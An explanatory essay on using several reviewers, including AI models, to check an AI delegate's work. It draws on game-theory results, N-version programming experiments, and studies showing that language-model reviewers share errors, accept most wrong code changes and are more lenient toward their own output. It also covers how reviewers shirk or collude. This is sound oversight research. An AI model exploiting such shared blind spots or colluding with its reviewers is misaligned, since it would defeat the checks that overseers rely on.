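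The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. For pins on a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In the paper's notation, U₁, U₂ and so on are the models' utilities, u is the user's, and the w's are weights. The condition is that some choice of weights and some constant c satisfy

|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c − u| ≤ ε

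for every action and every state of the world. All utilities run from 0 to 1, and ε is the largest remaining error.

With squared loss, the condition comes down to ideal points. The average of several squared distances from different points equals the squared distance from their average point plus a constant, and c absorbs the constant. On a line, the weighted averages of the reviewers' ideal points fill the stretch from the lowest to the highest. The principal is inside if there are reviewers on both sides of her. For the committees at 20 and 75, the weights are 5/11 and 6/11:

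5/11 × 20 + 6/11 × 75 = 50

This doesn't work with plain distance. A weighted average of the two distances is a straight line between 20 and 75, so it never has its best point at 50.

With two objectives, reviewers on both sides of each objective are not enough. Suppose that a principal wants a code change to score 50 on speed and 50 on caution. Three reviewers, A, B and C, have these ideal points:

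| Reviewer | Speed | Caution | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 1/4 |
| B | 40 | 80 | 1/4 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 1/2 |

The weighted average is 50 on both objectives, so she is inside the hull. If a reviewer at (70, 70) replaces C, one reviewer still wants less than she does on each objective and two want more. But each reviewer's preferred scores now add up to at least 120, so the scores in any weighted average do too. Hers add up to 100, so she is outside the hull, and the nearest point in it is (60, 60).

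#### Why competition helps

An example in an appendix to the paper shows the mechanism. A judge must convict or acquit a defendant who is guilty with probability 2/3. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer both know the truth. Their payoffs are:

| Verdict | Judge | Prosecutor | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convict the guilty | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Convict the innocent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Acquit the guilty | 1 | 0 | 1 |
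| Acquit the innocent | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The judge's payoff is always the sum of the two lawyers' payoffs, so the condition holds exactly, apart from the scale. If she learns the truth, the expected payoffs are 2 for her, 4/3 for the prosecutor and 2/3 for the defence. Suppose some other arrangement gives her less than 2. The lawyers' payoffs then also add up to less than 2, so at least one lawyer gets less than they would if the judge learned the truth. That lawyer would gain by revealing everything, so the arrangement cannot be an equilibrium.

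This works only if the lawyers take each other into account. If each ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict on the prior odds anyway. The defence always identifies the innocent but passes off half of the guilty as innocent. The judge then gets 5/3. The prosecutor gets only 2/3 and would do better by revealing the truth, but doesn't know it. Two AI models whose developers never considered that a user would compare their answers may be in the same position.

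#### The three theorems

Collina and colleagues treat the developers as the players. Each developer commits its model to a rule for conducting conversations, much as a company fixes a model's weights before releasing it. The user knows the rules and responds to them. The theorems put a lower bound on the user's utility in every equilibrium among the developers.

| Theorem | What the user does | What else must hold | What she gets |
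|---|---|---|---|
| First | Consults all the models and makes the best use of what she learns | A perfectly aligned model could teach her the best action | Within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned model would give her |
| Second | Reports her beliefs honestly, and favours better actions without always choosing the best | Her information and the models' information largely overlap | Within 2ε of the best possible, minus further errors |
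| Third | Tests all the models and then uses only the best one | Nothing about the information | Within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned model would give her |

The first theorem generalises the judge's example. The second allows for a user who learns only roughly how good each action is. Under the paper's formula, though, a user choosing between two actions needs about 600 trillion rounds of conversation for her estimates to be within 0.1 of the truth with 99 percent probability. That is a worst case, and real conversations might settle much sooner. The third theorem looks the most practical, since companies do test several models and then sign a contract with one.

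All three make strong assumptions about strategy. Developers must care about what the user finally does, even when she uses a competitor's model, so the analysis doesn't cover a developer that cares only about winning the contract. Each developer must also be able to release the model that a perfectly aligned developer would have released. That is reasonable if misalignment comes from commercial interests, but not if nobody knows how to build such a model. Collina and colleagues describe their analysis as highly stylised. They acknowledge that equilibria of such games are hard to compute, and that developers may not be committed to any strategy if their models change over time.

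Commitment matters a great deal. Suppose there is a single model whose preferred policy is always 30 points below the user's. The user knows this bias and corrects for it, so vagueness gains the model nothing and hurts it as much as it hurts her. A developer that could commit would therefore make the model completely honest, whereas in cheap talk a committee with the same bias reveals nothing. With commitment, then, the convex hull condition is sufficient for a good result but not necessary.

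#### Simulations and tests of the condition

Collina and colleagues simulated a simple version of the third game, with one message per model and at most six models. In every case, even the worst equilibrium gave the user at least what the theorem guaranteed, and usually more. Sometimes it gave exactly that, so the bound cannot be improved in general. Adding a second model brought a significant gain in most cases.

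They also tested whether a user's preferences tend to lie near the hull. In one test, GPT-4.1 mini rated 1,000 ethical scenarios under a base prompt that stood for the user, then under 100 rewordings that stood for imperfectly aligned models. The best weighted average of the 100 sets of ratings had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single set. In a similar test with films, where the target was real viewers' average rating, the reduction was about 71 percent.

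The simple average did badly in both tests, and for films it was worse than the best single persona. This undermines one of the paper's reasons for expecting the condition to hold. If developers all aim at the user's preferences and miss in random directions, a simple average of enough models should come close to those preferences. With ten actions and ten states, the paper's formula requires 415 independent models to bring ε down to 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. The film personas evidently did not miss the viewers' ratings in random directions. The tests also measure average error, whereas ε in the theorems is the largest error over all cases.

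### When every reviewer shares one bias

Suppose that a principal wants 50 and her reviewers want 60, 70 and 80. Every weighted average of the reviewers' positions is at least 60. Adding a reviewer at 90 doesn't lower that minimum, and adding one at 55 lowers it only to 55, so the principal is still outside the reviewers' convex hull. She will be inside it only if at least one reviewer wants less than 50.

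The judge's example shows how the principal can lose when all the reviewers are biased in the same direction. Suppose the defence lawyer is replaced by a second prosecutor, or by a hundred. Every prosecutor prefers convicting an innocent defendant to acquitting one, so every weighted average of their payoffs is also higher when an innocent defendant is convicted, whereas the judge prefers to acquit. If all the prosecutors reveal nothing, the judge convicts everyone and gets 5/3. No prosecutor can gain by telling the truth, because that would only free the innocent.

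If reviewers vary somewhat at random, adding more of them can eventually help. If AI models' ideal points varied independently around 60 with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 10, about one model in six would be below 50, and ten models would have an 82 percent chance of including at least one. If the standard deviation were 3, even a hundred models would have only a 4 percent chance. In the second case, the principal would do better to look for one reviewer with a different bias, or to create one through instructions. Sumner did something like this with Bun when he told the reviewers to assume that the code was wrong, though an instruction may not fully offset what a model learned in training.

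If the principal can't find such a reviewer, she may still be able to change how the reviewers communicate. Valsecchi describes a 2002 model by Wolinsky in which a principal chooses between two actions, and many experts share a bias but each hold a separate piece of evidence. If she divides the experts into groups, lets them talk only within their group, and takes one report from each group, she learns more than they would like to reveal. Each group knows its report matters only when it would change the decision, so it chooses its report with that case in mind.

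To test whether AI models surround their users' preferences, Collina and colleagues compared survey answers from nine language models with those of individual Americans, using a dataset from 2023. On four sets of questions, with 50 randomly chosen people for each, the best weighted combination of models matched a person's answers better than any single model did, and the match generally improved as they added models. But the nine models are several generations behind current ones, and a model's opinions on public issues may be weak evidence of how it prefers to fix a bug. Their ethics and film tests don't supply the missing evidence, because the imperfectly aligned models in them were reworded prompts, not separately developed models. The paper leaves open how anyone could check whether a given collection of models surrounds a user's preferences.

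## How much a second reviewer adds when reviewers share errors

Two unbiased reviewers can still approve the same bad work if they make the same mistakes. The classic argument for redundancy assumes that their mistakes differ. Martin Landau, a political scientist, opened *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) with a flight whose pilot compensated for a rudder problem by using other features of the aircraft. Landau concluded that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system", and he thought the same held for organisations. He warned that an organisation with only the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors, in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021). Jonathan Bendor developed the argument for public agencies in *Parallel Systems* (1985).

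The argument for overlapping reviewers depends on multiplying their miss rates, as in the example of the two antipoverty programmes. If two reviewers each independently miss 20 percent of faults, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent. A third such reviewer reduces this to 0.8 percent.

If the misses are correlated, the share of faults that both reviewers miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Two reviewers both miss a share p² + ρp(1 − p) of the faults, where p is the share that each reviewer misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. ρ is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both reviewers always miss the same faults. The first term is the share both would miss by chance, and the second is the excess due to correlation. With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12 of the faults, three times the share for independent reviewers.

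| Correlation | Faults both reviewers miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

Reviewers don't have to talk to each other, let alone collude, for their misses to be correlated. It is enough that some faults are harder to find than others. Two different patterns of difficulty both give a correlation of 0.5:

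- A third of the faults are hard, and each reviewer independently misses 60 percent of those. Everybody catches the rest.
- A ninth of the faults are invisible to every reviewer. Each reviewer independently misses 10 percent of the rest.

With two reviewers, nobody could tell these patterns apart from the miss rates. With more reviewers, the patterns diverge:

| Number of reviewers | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if some faults are hard | Missed by all, if some faults are invisible |
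|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 7.2% | 11.2% |
| 10 | almost none | 0.2% | 11.1% |

The correlation between two reviewers therefore doesn't show what a third would add.

Averaging has a similar limit. For the two careless delegates who land on 35 or 65, it halves the expected loss from 225 to 112.5 only if their errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.5, the loss falls only to about 169. Adding more delegates with the same correlation brings the loss closer to 112.5 but never below it, so even an unlimited number would do no better than two independent ones. The error they have in common acts like a shared bias, which averaging can't remove.

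### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers tried to use this kind of redundancy in N-version programming. Several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the system turned the lights red whenever their outputs differed. That protects against a mistake in one program, but if both make the same mistake, their outputs match and the safeguard doesn't turn the lights red.

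In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran a million further tests and checked every output against that of a trusted reference program.

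Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that about 127 such tests would be expected if the failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

In an extreme case, a program from Virginia failed 323 of a million tests and one from Irvine failed 936. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of tests that both failed would have been less than one. In fact, the Irvine program failed all 323 tests that the Virginia program failed, so it was useless as a check on the Virginia program. Yet the correlation between their failures was only about 0.59, because the Irvine program also failed 613 other tests.

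When failures are rare, even a weak correlation between them makes joint failures much more common. If two programs each fail once in a thousand tests and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million tests. A correlation of 0.1 makes joint failures about a hundred times as common. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs.

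About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For example, several students checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking at the angle between them. They remembered that the angle could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Using students from separate universities didn't prevent shared faults, since in the preliminary analysis every common fault turned up at both. Experience didn't prevent them either, as the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with others.

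Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody, and that testing removes the unusual mistakes first and leaves the common ones. Either would reduce how much a second reviewer adds, since that reviewer sees only what the delegate's own checks have let through. The experiment covered a single small problem, though, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

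Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the initial tests. In a million further tests, at least two programs failed the same test 429 times, when about 115 such cases would be expected if failures were independent. Changing the programming language hardly helped. Shape of Code counts between 424 and 426 joint failures within each language, so on almost every test that more than one program failed, at least two programs in each language must have failed.

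Redundancy still helped when Ron and colleagues let three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed, but the other 5,452 averaged about 416 failures, slightly more than the average single program. Nobody could have known in advance which kind of trio they had. If the failures had been independent, the average trio would have failed less than once.

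Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weak places in the specification. Knight and Leveson, who had rewritten that specification after trouble with an earlier version, thought none of the faults their programs shared came from it. If Ron and colleagues are right about their own programs, a reviewer who judges the work against the specification its writer used will often misread it in the same way.

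### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Studies of language models measure shared errors in several ways, and most of the results don't fit directly into the formula for ρ.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they chose the same one 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent at random.

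This measure shows how often the principal would get a warning when both models are wrong. If they are wrong in different ways, she can see that they disagree and look into it herself. At 60 percent agreement, she gets that warning in only two out of five of these cases. The measure doesn't show how often both models are wrong.

Using a reviewer from another company helps only a little. On the first leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies, after adjusting for accuracy. On the second, the difference was about 7 points. Accuracy mattered more on the first leaderboard, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often. The only questions that better models still get wrong may be those with a tempting wrong answer.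 Errors in the answer key could also explain some of the agreement, since two good models that both gave the true answer would be marked wrong.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions, and compared the ratings with their own. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. This is closer to ρ, but the human ratings are also opinions.

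*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures how similar models are after subtracting the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. By this measure too, more capable models are more alike. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and a different architecture did not seem enough to reverse it.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes are now known. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. These figures probably overstate how many flaws the models share. Nobody can foresee a coin toss, so three perfect forecasters would all answer 50 percent, and their errors would have a correlation of 1. The models' training data may also have included some of the answers.

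### Models that judge their own work

A model can favour its own answers without any preference for itself. Kim and colleagues used one model to judge the others' multiple-choice answers, counting an answer as right if it matched the judge's own. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right and a weaker model gets 60. The judge marks 12 of the weaker model's 40 wrong answers as right because it gave the same wrong answers, and marks 2 of the weaker model's right answers as wrong because it got those questions wrong itself. The weaker model then scores 70 instead of 60.

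Judges inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves, in some cases more so when the model came from the judge's own company. They also underrated models better than themselves, because a judge can't give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong. A reviewer chosen to check a more capable delegate has the same problem.

### Ten models review each other's code

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) directly test AI reviewers, using current models. They gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests drawn from the histories of real software projects. They checked whether each change was right with tests based on those the projects' developers had written. The agents never saw the tests or the results.

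The agents tended to fail on the same chains. On the first attempt, all ten agents completed the same 16 percent of the 280 chains, and all ten failed another 16 percent. If their failures had been independent, fewer than one chain would be expected in either group. Stronger models completed the same requests as weaker ones, plus others, which limits what a weaker model can add as a check on a stronger one.

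For the review experiment, Cuadron and Gupta took 109 pairs of changes from each of the ten models. Each pair had one wrong change and one correct change for the same request. Each model then reviewed all 2,180 changes, one at a time, without being told which model had written them. It could write and run its own tests before accepting or rejecting a change. A reviewer counted as telling a pair apart if it rejected the wrong change and accepted the correct one.

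| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted | Correct changes rejected | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 9.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 8.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
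| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | 3.7% |

The seven lenient reviewers accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong changes. The three strict ones, all GPT models, rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct changes. The models usually gave the correct and the wrong change in a pair the same verdict. Tossing a coin for each change would accept only the correct one in 25 percent of pairs, more than any of the models managed, but it would also accept only the wrong one in another 25 percent. GPT-6 Astra accepted only the correct change in about 9 percent of pairs and only the wrong one in roughly 7 percent, so its verdicts contained almost no information about which change was correct. Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 19 percent and roughly 4 percent.

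Each GPT model accepted 68 to 82 percent of its own wrong changes but only 37 to 52 percent of other models'. The GPT models also rejected fewer of their own correct changes, so they were more lenient toward their own code, not simply better at judging it. The difference was smaller for Claude Opus 5.5, which accepted 91 percent of its own wrong changes and 75 percent of others'. Since the reviewers didn't know who had written each change, a likely explanation is that a model interprets a request the same way each time and so accepts code that fits that interpretation. It might also respond to familiar style, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

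The GPT models were strict even when reviewing one another's code, which suggests that a different model from the same company can avoid at least this kind of leniency. Instructing a lenient reviewer to assume the code is wrong, as Bun's reviewers were instructed, may make it stricter. But the GPT results show that a strict reviewer can be just as poor at telling good code from bad.

#### Why more reviewers of this quality add little

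Suppose that 20 of every 100 changes are wrong and that the reviewers' rates stay the same. Claude Opus 5.5 accepts about 89 changes, of which 15 are wrong. The share of wrong changes falls from 20 percent to about 17.3 percent.

Now add GPT-6 Astra and let either reviewer reject a change. Even if the two make independent mistakes, the second reviewer removes about 9 more wrong changes and 43 correct ones. About 37 changes remain, and 16.9 percent of them are wrong. The principal has lost more than half of her good code for an improvement of less than half a percentage point. (Other rules for combining verdicts shift the balance between the two kinds of error, but they can't create information that the reviewers don't have.)

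In principle, a majority vote of enough weak reviewers can be reliable. The models were right in 53 percent of all reviews. If reviewers were right that often on good and bad code alike, and their errors were independent, a majority vote of about 750 of them would be right 95 percent of the time. But if the correlation between their errors were only 0.1, the vote would be right only about 58 percent of the time, even with an unlimited number of reviewers.

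#### What the reviewers lacked

The reviewers did not have the hidden tests, and the tests they wrote were a poor substitute. A reviewer that misreads a request writes tests that fit the misreading. The reviewers' tests ran in at least 94 percent of reviews, but they failed the wrong change and passed the correct one in only 2 to 13 percent of cases, depending on the reviewer.

The cases were also hard by design. Every wrong change was one its author had submitted as finished, usually after its own tests had passed, so the easy mistakes were already gone. Reviewers would presumably do better on first drafts.

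Some requests may also have been unclear, because a language model wrote them from the developers' tests and no human has yet checked that they contain everything the tests require. In a separate trial, four models wrote tests from the requests alone, and only 30 to 56 percent of those test sets passed the developers' own correct code. Three different models had approved every request as specific enough, but if models share blind spots, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent approvals would be. If a request allows two readings, reviewers can't be blamed for accepting the wrong one. Whether or not the reviewers are at fault, the principal has the same problem, because the request doesn't contain the information needed to settle the matter.

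After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the work. This raised the average share of completed chains from 51 to 59 percent, although the repairs also broke working features more often. For two models tested further, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of reporting only that verification had failed. These messages were always accurate. Most of the gain disappeared when Cuadron and Gupta also rejected half of the correct changes at random, roughly as the strict reviewers did.

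### Same subject, different evidence

A principal who wants independent reviewers has to design for independence. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers study how backup parts could fail together and change the design accordingly, rather than relying on chance to make the parts fail differently. By the same reasoning, the principal could give reviewers different evidence, tools, tests or standards.

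A weaker second reviewer can be the better choice if its errors are unrelated to the first reviewer's. Suppose the first reviewer misses 20 percent of faults. Adding an equally good reviewer whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's leaves 12 percent of faults undetected. Adding one that misses 40 percent, but independently, leaves only 0.2 × 0.4 = 8 percent. The independent reviewer is the better choice as long as it misses less than 60 percent of faults.

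Giving reviewers different evidence may be the most promising of these. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents worked together. In 72 percent of them, a search result, a message from another agent or something else in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed. In 88 percent of those cases, no agent acted on that evidence. A reviewer could have caught many of these errors by reading the unused evidence, but not by reading only the final answer.

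Wang and colleagues used a language model to identify the contradictions, and it had the information that the runs had failed. They did not examine successful runs, where a reviewer might find just as many apparent contradictions and raise false alarms. They also did not test whether such a reviewer would have acted on what it read.

Giving reviewers different standards can reveal mistakes in the instructions. In an earlier software experiment that Knight and Leveson describe, two people wrote separate specifications for the same program, and a formal comparison exposed faults before anyone wrote code. Another experiment used specifications in three languages, but one person wrote all three, so the same misunderstanding could appear in each.

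Reviewers can differ only so much, because they must still examine the same thing. Suppose a subagent has changed how an invoicing program handles dates. One reviewer could read the code while another runs the program on last year's invoices and compares the results with the bank's records. Both can catch a mistake about leap years, and they would miss it for different reasons. If the principal instead gives the date code to one reviewer and the invoice layout to the other, their errors will be unrelated, but she is back to a division of labour. Only one reviewer checks each part, so at a miss rate of 20 percent, 20 percent of the faults survive.

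The House Agriculture and Financial Services committees will probably make different mistakes about a crypto bill, but those differences help only if both committees examine the same provisions. King found that committees sharing a bill tended not to do so.

Independent errors also produce more false alarms if either reviewer may stop the work. Suppose each reviewer wrongly objects to 10 percent of good changes. Then 19 percent of good changes get at least one objection if the reviewers' errors are independent, compared with 14.5 percent if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

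## Reviewers who shirk or collude

Reviewers can fail unintentionally, because they share blind spots, or strategically, by shirking or colluding. A reviewer *shirks* if it skips a laborious check because it expects another reviewer to do it. Reviewers *collude* if they review the work leniently under a spoken or unspoken arrangement with each other or the delegate. Adding reviewers makes shirking more tempting but can make collusion harder, because more parties have to stay silent.

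### Leaving the check to somebody else

Suppose every reviewer gains 100 if at least one of them checks the work, and each reviewer who checks loses 20 in effort. A lone reviewer will check, because a net gain of 80 is better than nothing. With two reviewers, each would prefer that the other do the checking. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

If the reviewers can't agree on who will check, each may check only some of the time. Let n be the number of reviewers and q the chance that any one of them skips the check. A reviewer who checks gets 80 for certain. One who skips gets 100 unless all the others skip too, so it expects 100(1 − qⁿ⁻¹). In equilibrium the two amounts must be equal, since otherwise every reviewer would choose the better option. This gives

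qⁿ⁻¹ = 0.2

The chance that nobody checks is then

qⁿ = 0.2^(n/(n−1))

| Reviewers | Chance that each one checks | Average number of checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 1.7 | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 1.7 | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 1.6 | 17% |

Beyond the second reviewer, the principal gets hardly any more checking, and the chance of no check at all rises toward 20 percent.

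One reviewer looks best in this table only because the table assumes that checks never fail. Suppose instead that a check finds a fault 80 percent of the time, that misses are independent, and that each reviewer gains 100 if anyone finds the fault. A lone reviewer then misses 20 percent of faults. In the matching equilibrium, two reviewers miss about 6 percent, three 12.5 percent, five 18 percent and ten 21 percent. Two reviewers who sometimes shirk therefore do much better than one, and not much worse than two who always check, who would miss 4 percent. The principal would do better with one reviewer than with eight or more.

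The reviewers could also take turns, with one responsible for each piece of work. Somebody would then always check, but the principal would lose the second check and again miss 20 percent of faults.

In Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?*, a former university department head describes this kind of shirking. Documents sometimes still had glaring errors after a series of administrators had reviewed them, apparently because everyone assumed somebody else would read carefully. He thinks a single reviewer would have done better in those cases, but says they were uncommon.

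### Several overseers of one agency

*Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard 2009) models two congressional committees that oversee the same agency. The committees are reviewers that can also reward or embarrass the agency. Both want it to carry out a project cheaply, but only the agency knows how much of the cost it could avoid. Each committee can pay for an audit, which may reveal this amount, and each learns what the other finds.

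Suppose learning the truth is worth 100 to each committee and an audit succeeds 80 percent of the time. The first audit is then worth 80 to each committee and 160 to both together. If it costs 100, neither committee will pay for it alone, although together they would gain 60. The committees agree completely about what the agency should do, so the loss arises only because there are two of them.

As audits become more accurate, the range of audit costs that lead to too little auditing grows. A more accurate audit is worth more to both committees, but the committee that pays for it ignores the benefit to the other.

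Gailmard finds that better audits can even leave the committees worse off. Suppose that an audit costs 20 and succeeds 72 percent of the time. A second audit matters only if the first fails, so it is worth 0.72 × 0.28 × 100, or about 20.2, to the committee that pays for it. Both committees therefore audit, and they learn the truth 92 percent of the time. If the success rate rises to 75 percent, the second audit is worth only 18.75, so one committee stops auditing and the chance of learning the truth falls to 75 percent.

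This drop depends on one committee doing all the auditing while the other does none. Gailmard argues that it would occur whichever equilibrium the committees reached, but in this example one equilibrium avoids it. In that equilibrium, each committee audits at random, about 98 percent of the time, and they learn the truth in 93 percent of cases.

A committee will audit more if it gains something the other can't share, such as publicity for exposing waste. Gailmard doubts that specialised oversight committees solve the problem, because more of what they produce benefits everyone. As evidence he considers only suggestive, he cites a 1990 book by Joel Aberbach, which found that oversight committees tended to have less developed information networks than other committees. Other remedies in his article include party leaders who enforce a fair division of the work, and lower audit costs. He suggests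 that Congress may have expanded committee staff in 1946 to lower these costs.

Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, studies the same kind of problem among the agents who do the work. A principal chooses how many agents to assign to a task, and the agents choose their policies or how hard to work. Extra agents can help her when their preferences differ from hers. They help less if even one agent's preferences are relatively close to hers, and several agents may then do worse than one because each leaves the work to the others. She may not need extra agents if she can take the task away from an agent that serves her badly.

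Divergent preferences might protect against shirking. On the line from 0 to 100, two reviewers at 50 want the same result, so each is content to let the other do the checking. The committee at 75 would be less willing to leave a bill to the committee at 20, because it would expect a result it disliked.

### Committees that defer to each other

Opposed reviewers can still collude if they deal with each other on more than one subject. According to Shepsle and Weingast, it is generally accepted that legislators defer to a congressional committee on its own subject and expect the same deference in return.

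Suppose the committee at 20 writes the farm bill and the committee at 75 writes the banking bill. The floor passes each bill as written unless the other committee objects, in which case the floor learns enough to move the bill to 50. Each committee's loss on a bill is its distance from the outcome, doubled for the bill it wrote.

| | Loss to the committee at 20 | Loss to the committee at 75 |
|---|---|---|
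| Both defer | 55 | 55 |
| Both object | 90 | 75 |
| Only this committee objects | 30 | 25 |

Both committees are better off if both defer than if both object. The principal gets 20 on farming and 75 on banking, for a total squared loss of 1,525, whereas objections would have brought both bills to 50. The biases that make these committees good checks on each other over a single bill don't help her here, because each committee cares more about keeping control of its own subject.

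Each committee is also tempted to cheat. The committee at 75 can reduce its loss by 30 if it objects to the farm bill while the other committee still defers. But if this ends the arrangement, its loss will be 20 higher in every later session. Deference is therefore stable if, after each session, there is at least a 60 percent chance that the two committees will face each other again in the next session.

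Committees can also punish members who break the arrangement. When Senator James Buckley of New York tried to cut back a bill full of local water projects, the only result was the loss of a project in New York. Shepsle and Weingast also quote a chairman of the House Ways and Means Committee as saying of an obstructive colleague, "I wouldn't support anything he wanted, even if the deal was for everlasting happiness."

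Shepsle and Weingast don't think reciprocity and punishment alone can explain committee power. Members often have good reason to oppose a committee, and the terms of deference are too vague for anyone to say exactly what breaks them. Punishment works best if a committee's bills come up regularly, matter to many members, and contain separate benefits for each of them. A public works committee meets these conditions, but a specialised one such as Agriculture has little to withhold from an urban member. They therefore put more weight on the second chance to block a bill that committees get in conference.

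### Buying a reviewer's silence

Collusion between a reviewer and the delegate is easier to prevent with more than one reviewer. Suppose that a delegate would pay up to 100 to hide a fault, and that the principal offers 60 to the first reviewer who reports it. A lone reviewer will accept 80 to keep quiet. If two reviewers know about the fault, the delegate has to offer each more than 60, because either could report it alone and collect the reward. The total is then more than 120, which exceeds the 100 the delegate is willing to pay.

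In 1999, the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort made a related case for dividing a regulator's powers between two regulators. In their model, each regulator has only part of the information about a firm. This leaves each less able to abuse its position, which makes it easier to prevent the firm from capturing them.

The protection fails if the reviewers can hold each other to a deal. Two reviewers who negotiate as one give up a single reward of 60, so they could accept 80 and take 40 each. Each would still gain by breaking the deal and reporting alone, so it holds only if they trust each other or can punish whoever breaks it. Repeated dealings, like those between committees, make both easier.

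Collusion between advisers can help the principal. Martimort and Aggey Semenov compared competing and colluding interest groups in a 2008 model where the groups influence a legislature only through what they tell it. The legislature did better with competition when the groups' preferences were far from its own. When their preferences were closer, it did better with a strong coalition whose members shared what they knew. A weak coalition, whose members could not rely on each other to be truthful, was always inefficient.

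### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested ways to stop both shirking and collusion in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured the pollution and reported it to the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor, so a reputation for leniency helped auditors get work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

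Auditors reported that 93 percent of plants were within the legal limit for particulate air pollution, but when independent teams took the same measurement, 59 percent of their readings were above the limit. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, compared with 19 percent of the independent readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For a randomly chosen half, Duflo and colleagues changed the system in four ways:

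- They assigned the auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

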